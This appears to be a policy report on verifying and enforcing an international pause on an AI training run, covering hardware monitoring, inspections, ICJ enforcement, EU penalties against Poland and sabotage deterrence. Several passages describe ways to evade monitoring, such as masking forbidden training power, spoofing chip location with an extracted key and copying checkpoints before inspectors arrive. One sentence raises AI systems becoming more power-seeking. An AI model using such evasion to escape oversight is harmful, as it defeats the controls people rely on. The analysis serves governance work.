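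Chips could eventually do some of the monitoring themselves. One design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, places a secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it communicates with. Trying to open the enclosure destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

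Al Ramiah and colleagues also recommend offline licensing. A chip would work only while it had a valid licence for a limited amount of computing, and a regulator could enforce a pause by refusing to issue the next licence. This would be faster than waiting for a developer to obey, but it would also give the regulator a switch that a hacker or a hostile government might try to use. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly the hardware ones, are not ready.

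### A copy somewhere else

Continuing the Japanese run abroad from a copied checkpoint at a useful speed would take a lot of chips. With 5,000 chips instead of 100,000, a day's progress would take about 20 days, and with 16 chips, about 17 years.

Using a finished model is much easier than training one. A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, with one-byte weights, fits on a single server containing eight H100s. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for groups of more than 16 such chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). That limit makes sense for preventing large training runs, but it would not reveal a stolen or hidden copy being used to attack computer networks. Scher and Thiergart suggest using very strong security to keep the weights from leaving the data centre, and then watching that data centre closely.

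For larger groups, inspectors could start with a registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so new ones are fairly easy to count as they leave the factory. Inspectors could count the older ones at each site and put up cameras to see whether any left. Chips that have already gone missing would be harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Several hundred thousand would be enough for a very large secret training run.

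A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply would make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The chip signs each reply with a secret key to confirm its identity. Someone who extracted the key could use another computer near the server to answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security problem.

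Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that customers could choose to install to track the location of their chips. The software could help an honest company show that nobody had smuggled its chips abroad, but a cheat would not install it. A chip's location also doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

Finding undeclared sites depends heavily on people. Engineers, builders or electricity suppliers may notice something odd, and spies may intercept a message about it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well because they can reveal many kinds of cheating and have a long record in other fields. But a tip might arrive at any time, from the second day of a 30-day pause to two years later. AI may also make secrets easier to keep. If a developer's models write most of its code, it may need to tell only a few engineers about a hidden run.

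An inspectorate would do best to combine these methods. A cheat might disguise the power used by forbidden training by running permitted work alongside it, but would then also have to falsify the workload records, hide the network traffic and keep the staff quiet. Even so, Canada could only judge how much hidden computing was likely, and could not prove that there was none.

### Equipment that has to be there already

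A secure processor that takes two years to develop can't help with a pause that lasts thirty days. Simple methods also take time to set up. Inspectors need visas, somewhere to work, and an agreement about which rooms they may enter. Inspectors can learn more from a power meter if they know how much power the site uses in a normal week. Counting the chips is less useful if the developer had a month's warning to move some of them.

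Even surprise inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention can be slow. Any member can request one of another member, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The host may then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site, so five days could pass between the notice and their entry. In that time, a developer could copy a checkpoint and delete its logs many times over, while moving barrels of chemicals out of a factory would be risky and visible. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

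If Japan had made no preparations but wanted to cooperate, its own officials could still watch engineers cancel the job, ask the electricity company for readings, and copy the logs before anyone edited them, all in the first day. Foreign inspectors might arrive later that week, so Canada would have to rely on the Japanese officials' account of the most important hours, much as The Gambia had to rely on Myanmar's reports.

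An AI treaty could solve much of this by requiring basic monitoring at every very large data centre, whether or not anyone suspected a danger. The minimum might be a chip register, sealed meters and cameras, and logs that the developer can't alter. Inspectors would need standing permission to enter, and the developer would have to keep an up-to-date list of checkpoints and backups. Without that list, nobody would know how many copies existed before the order.

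Permanent monitoring would be imperfect, and it would be expensive for companies that had done nothing wrong. It would mostly help when a government and its developer were willing to pause but needed to reassure a rival. That may be the most realistic use of a pause order, because a government that planned to ignore one would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors attach equipment to its computers.

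### Trade secrets, military secrets and surveillance

AI developers have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Their training code and data may be worth billions of dollars, and a rival could save months of work just by learning which experiments had failed.

Most of the proposed answers limit what inspectors see. Location checks can reveal a chip's general area without anyone entering the building, and network limits work without access to code. Some Nvidia chips already offer a protected area that runs only software both sides have approved, so testers can get results from a model while the developer keeps its weights hidden. Scher and Thiergart warn that these chips may not yet be secure enough against a well-funded state.

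The inspector could also be an AI system that both governments trust. It could read the developer's code and records, report only whether the forbidden run was continuing, and then have its memory wiped. This would be very useful if it worked, but Canada and Japan would first have to agree that nobody had tampered with the inspector, and their dispute might be about whether advanced AI systems could be trusted at all.

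Military secrecy is harder to accommodate. Armed forces and spy agencies use AI too, and an enemy could use a full register of data centres as a list of targets in a war. Exempting military sites would address that concern, but a government could then move the paused run to an army base. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a compromise called managed access, under which the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers while inspectors are present. That works for chemical inspections, but inspectors checking an AI pause would need to examine the computers themselves.

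A partial answer is to let inspectors confirm the number of chips at a military site and the speed of the connections leaving the building, without learning anything about individual jobs. Two powerful states might accept this because each would get the same protection. But it would leave much of the site's activity unchecked, which matters especially if the site has enough chips for a dangerous training run.

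Monitoring can also threaten people who have nothing to do with dangerous training. If cloud companies had to identify every large customer and record what each one computed, an authoritarian government could use the records to find dissidents or suppress research it disliked. Watching only large groups of chips would leave ordinary users alone, but many universities and small companies would still face inspection. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research and use interviews to check that scientists were obeying.

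A temporary pause on one run needs much less than that. Inspectors would have to know what the chips at one developer's sites were doing, and whether large amounts of computing elsewhere were unaccounted for. They would rarely need to know what customers had asked a chatbot, and a treaty could forbid them from collecting that information. It could also require them to delete most routine records after a few months, although this would make it harder to investigate a breach that a whistleblower revealed two years later.

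## Pressure and penalties when an order is ignored

If inspectors report that the developer in Japan has restarted its training run, the court that ordered the pause has nobody to send to the data centre to stop it. The court can rule that Japan broke the order, but such rulings have often come years later. Faster pressure has to come from other governments, and it will work only if they can withhold something that Japan or the developer needs.

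### The Security Council's unused power

Under Article 94(1) of the UN Charter, every member promises to comply with the "decision" of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in any case to which it is a party. If a state fails to carry out a "judgment", Article 94(2) lets the other side turn to the Security Council, which may decide on measures to enforce it. Article 94(2) may not cover provisional measures, because they are a decision but not clearly a judgment. Ramsden and Jiang think the wording probably excludes them, while Wiheba (2024) calls the question unsettled in *A Primer on the Relationship between the Security Council and the International Court*.

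The answer has not mattered much, because the Council has never used Article 94(2) to enforce a judgment either. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, it asked the Council to act, but the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. In 2002 Honduras asked the Council for help with a judgment about its border with El Salvador, and the Council made no recommendation.

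Wiheba adds that it is unclear which part of the Charter governs such a vote. The United States blocked Nicaragua's resolution with its veto, but if the vote counts as peaceful settlement, a party to the dispute has to abstain, and the United States should not have been able to do so.

The Council could also use its general powers over threats to the peace, which apply whether or not an order counts as a "judgment". Sebutinde thinks the Council will not enforce a judgment, "much less provisional measures", unless the breach is serious enough to be such a threat. These powers are also subject to the veto, which the Soviet Union used to block sanctions over the American hostages in Iran. According to Ramsden and Jiang, Mexico objected to those sanctions because the court had also told both countries not to increase the tension between them, and sanctions would probably increase it.

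### Letting every state respond

Garay and colleagues want to get around the veto. International law lets a wronged state respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement. Countermeasures must be peaceful and proportionate, and must aim to make the wrongdoer comply. Canada could clearly take them if it had won the order against Japan, but it is much less clear that another state, such as Brazil, could.

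Garay and colleagues argue that Brazil could respond, because disobeying the court injures every state. The UN Charter forbids states to settle disputes by force, so they need peaceful alternatives, and the ICJ is a central one. A state that ignores the court weakens that alternative for everybody. It therefore owes every other state a duty to obey the court (an obligation *erga omnes*), and any of them may respond. The argument covers provisional measures as well as judgments.

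One objection to enforcement by other states is that the court's statute makes a decision binding only on the parties, and the Charter names only the Security Council as an enforcer. Garay and colleagues reply that the statute determines who must obey, but not to whom they owe obedience. The Charter says the Council "may" act, without excluding anyone else, and the injured state can already take countermeasures without the Council. They acknowledge that the US Supreme Court read Article 94(2) differently in *Medellín*, calling it the "sole remedy". Their reading seems possible, but it shows only that the texts leave room for such enforcement, not that states have accepted it.

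Critics might also fear chaos if nearly 200 governments could punish each other. Garay and colleagues answer that no state would have to respond, and that none could do so before the court ruled. They add that one act of disobedience harms the court only mildly, so outsiders could take only mild countermeasures. This reassurance is weaker for provisional measures, because the court may later find that it had no jurisdiction, as it did in the cases brought by Georgia and Qatar. Mild countermeasures are also unlikely to stop a government that considers its AI project vital.

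Another worry is that only powerful states would use the right. Garay and colleagues think weaker states could act together, partly through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. They also think imperfect enforcement is better than none. That is debatable if the United States could punish small countries under the new rule while few countries could bear the consequences of punishing it.

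Finally, some people do not want a stronger world court, or would prefer a global democracy. Garay and colleagues reply that if states may not go to war, they need a working alternative, and that global democracy would take much longer to achieve.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders may have no legal right to take countermeasures. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, did not endorse countermeasures by outsiders in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Hofer's *Third-Party Countermeasures* (2025) argues that the commission was correct, and that the many sanctions since then have not conclusively established such a right. Governments also disagree. In statements about cyberattacks, Costa Rica has accepted countermeasures by outsiders, while France has rejected them.

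Much of the pressure on an AI developer would not depend on this theory. A country can usually refuse to sell chips or issue visas without breaking any law, unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. It would need the theory to justify freezing another government's reserves or breaking a trade agreement.

### Three orders against Poland

The strongest working model is in the European Union, where the Court of Justice can attach a periodic penalty to provisional measures.

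In July 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża Forest, but the European Commission complained that the logging continued. In November, the court gave Poland 15 days to report what it had done and threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day. The court explained that its power to order provisional measures includes the power to discourage a state from ignoring them. The heavy logging machines left the forest within weeks, and the court never imposed the penalty. The threat probably helped, although Poland also changed its prime minister and environment minister that winter.

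In May 2021 the EU court ordered Poland to stop mining brown coal at Turów, near the Czech border. Poland kept mining and warned that closing the mine could interrupt local heating and drinking water. According to EU Reporter, the Czech Republic asked for a penalty of €5 million a day, and the court set it at €500,000. The Polish government called this "disproportionate" and said it would neither stop mining nor pay, according to CEJE (2021), a centre for European legal studies in Geneva. A Czech lawyer in Europe Beyond Coal's *Poland fined EUR 500,000 per day for violating EU court ruling* (2021) thought Poland would put up with even the €5 million a day that the Czechs had requested.

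The two governments settled in February 2022. Poland agreed to pay the Czech side €45 million, and the mine stayed open. Poland then argued that the settlement had cancelled the penalty. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a settlement cannot cancel penalties that have already fallen due (*The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal*, 2026). Under the same rule, an AI developer that trained for a month in defiance of an order would still owe that month's penalties after settling.

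The largest penalty concerned a disciplinary chamber of Poland's Supreme Court, which could punish judges for the content of their rulings. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work in July 2021, and in October it set a penalty of €1 million a day. Poland changed the law with effect from July 2022. In April 2023 the court decided that this met much of the order, and halved the penalty from then on. Poland sought to have the reduction backdated to July 2022 but lost (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system*, 2025). Notes from Poland's *EU court upholds €320m rule of law fine issued against Poland* (2025) reported that the new Polish government blamed its predecessor and planned to appeal.

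| | Białowieża Forest | Turów mine | Disciplinary chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 27 July 2017 | 21 May 2021 | 14 July 2021 |
| Penalty threatened or imposed | 20 November 2017 | 20 September 2021 | 27 October 2021 |
| Days between the two | 116 | 122 | 105 |
| Amount per day | At least €100,000, never imposed | €500,000 | €1 million, later €500,000 |
| What Poland did | Largely stopped logging | Kept mining, then settled | Changed the law in part |
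| Total before interest | None | €68.5 million | About €556.5 million |

Poland refused to pay either penalty, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Poland receives a large amount of EU farm and development money (Euronews, 2025). The 2025 judgment upheld about €320.2 million of deductions, including interest, for the last eleven months of the chamber penalty.

The European Commission could collect fines without Poland's consent because it could deduct them from EU funds before paying Poland. The ICJ controls no such fund. The United States and China are the two largest contributors to the UN budget, so the UN owes them little money from which it could deduct a fine.

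Collecting a penalty is also easier than getting a government to obey. Poland kept mining at Turów while the penalty accrued. The penalty over the disciplinary chamber may have helped persuade Poland to change it, but the EU was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money until Poland reformed its treatment of judges. That sum was more than sixty times the total penalty and probably mattered more.

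The court was also slow to act. In all three cases, more than 100 days passed between the first order and the penalty or threat, long enough for a developer to finish a 90-day training run.

### A fine large enough to matter

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day, and its spending has grown since. A penalty of €1 million a day would have added roughly 3 per cent to that daily figure, which a developer could treat as a minor cost of training.

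To deter a developer, the expected penalty has to exceed what the developer gains by disobeying. In the earlier invented example, a pause cost the developer a lead worth $10 billion. If the pause lasts 30 days and the developer is certain to pay, the penalty has to be about $333 million a day. If the chance of collecting it is only 50%, the penalty has to double to about $667 million a day.

Tying the penalty to a company's current income is of limited help, because AI developers and their investors care more about future income. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, allows periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, which is $5 million for a company that takes in $100 million a day.

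A court could instead start the penalty at €1 million and double it every day. The tenth day would cost €512 million, and the first ten days would cost just over €1 billion in total. This would get a board's attention quickly, but it could also bankrupt a company over a misunderstanding about what the order covered. If the host government wants the run to continue, it can also reimburse the developer.

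### Chips, customers and executives

Other governments could withhold things that are harder to replace than money. The table assumes that whoever can apply each form of pressure is willing to do so.

| Lever | Who controls it | How soon it could affect a run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips and chip-making machines | Mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Months or years | Installed chips keep working |
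| Rented cloud computing | Mostly American companies | Minutes | Many leading developers have their own data centres |
| Access to customers | Each importing country | Days or weeks, if the company gives in | The developer can still use the model itself |
| Licences and electricity | The host government | Hours | The host government may support the run |
| Personal penalties | The host government, or a country the executive visits | Days | Executives can avoid hostile countries |

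The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies first on export controls for chips and chipmaking equipment, aimed mainly at countries outside the agreement. These controls could be powerful because so few companies are involved. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle put pressure even on the United States, but Taiwan would be unlikely to cut off American companies because it depends on American weapons to deter China.

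An export ban would also do little to stop a training run already under way, though it could hinder the developer's next model. If a developer has 100,000 chips and 3 per cent of them fail each year, it loses about 250 a month, which would barely slow a 90-day run. For this reason, Scher and colleagues also want governments to locate and monitor existing chips.

Losing customers can hurt sooner, and companies that wanted to keep a market have often given in to regulators within days. But a ban takes a useful product away from the country that imposes it, and may provoke the developer's government. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

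Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, but executives bear personal penalties such as prison themselves. Scher and colleagues would require each member state to punish forbidden AI research severely enough to deter it, and cite the fines and imprisonment in America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Executives seem to respond to personal risk. France arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024 over crimes committed by its users. A month later, Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of rule-breakers in response to valid legal requests.

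For an AI pause, the offence should probably be narrow, such as knowingly restarting a run after receiving the order. Punishing executives merely because their model turned out to be dangerous would discourage them from reporting bad test results. Even with a narrow offence, executives whose own government ordered them to continue would have to disobey one order or the other.

### When pressure escalates

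The target of economic pressure can retaliate. In October 2025 China tightened its controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need, after the United States extended its export restrictions. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff before the two sides agreed a truce. A similar dispute over a pause order could make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on AI safety.

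*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It predicts that states will disable rivals' threatening AI projects instead of waiting for them to succeed. A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether the rival controls it or loses control of it. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

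Barnett and Scher describe how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and secret tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. The threat alone might deter countries from provocative projects. Past sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes makes the idea more plausible. But Barnett and Scher think the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and reliably sabotage it.

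*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the governments must also share the belief that pushing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. If one government doubts this, it may carry on until somebody attacks, and the conflict could turn nuclear. Better chips and training methods would probably make the arrangement temporary. It might also encourage states to build AI systems that favour their own side and police their rivals, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power.

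The paper acknowledges that an AI race also raises the risk of war, and that deterrence could buy time for safety research. The case against sabotage is therefore not overwhelming if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but it is much stronger if the alternative is a negotiated pause with inspectors.

An ICJ order would not make an attack legal. Countermeasures may not involve force, and normally only self-defence or Security Council authorisation could justify using it. Force would also be a poor response when the court has taken only a first look at the evidence. In the earlier example, low probabilities were enough to justify a short pause because a mistake would leave some chips idle for a month, whereas a mistaken strike could kill people and start a war.

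### Penalties that start by themselves

In the Turów and disciplinary cases, the court needed a new request and a new decision before any penalty began. An AI treaty could remove that delay by fixing the response in advance, as the 2015 Iran deal did with its clause restoring sanctions. Once inspectors certified a breach, chip deliveries to the developer would stop the same day. Because this would not require a vote, governments would not have to vote to punish an ally and could not demand favours in exchange for their votes.

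This would be faster than Poland's penalties, but chips already installed would keep running after deliveries stopped, and a developer that expected a halt could stockpile chips. Automatic steps would work better if they removed something the current run needed. Cloud contracts could require the provider to cut off any run named in an order. If chips someday need short-lived licences to operate, the regulator could stop renewing those licences. A national law could make an international pause order binding on developers as soon as they received it, which would also fill the gap that *Medellín* exposed in the United States.

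A deposit could give enforcers the kind of leverage the EU had over Poland. The 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money into an account for paying American claimants, and Iran promised to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Governments or large AI developers could deposit money before starting their biggest runs and lose part of it for each day they ignored a pause order. But the deposit would have to be $10 billion to match the lead in the earlier example, even for a single 30-day pause.

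Inspectors can be wrong, and automatic penalties would leave no time to contest their findings, so the early steps should be easy to reverse. Suppliers could hold chips in a warehouse for a week without cancelling the sale, and the daily sums could stay in the account until a court confirmed the breach.

Even then, someone has to keep the promise when an order is ignored. The United States would have to let Nvidia stop supplying an American developer, and it could break that promise with one instruction to the company. Money already deposited in a bank in a third country would be harder to take back.
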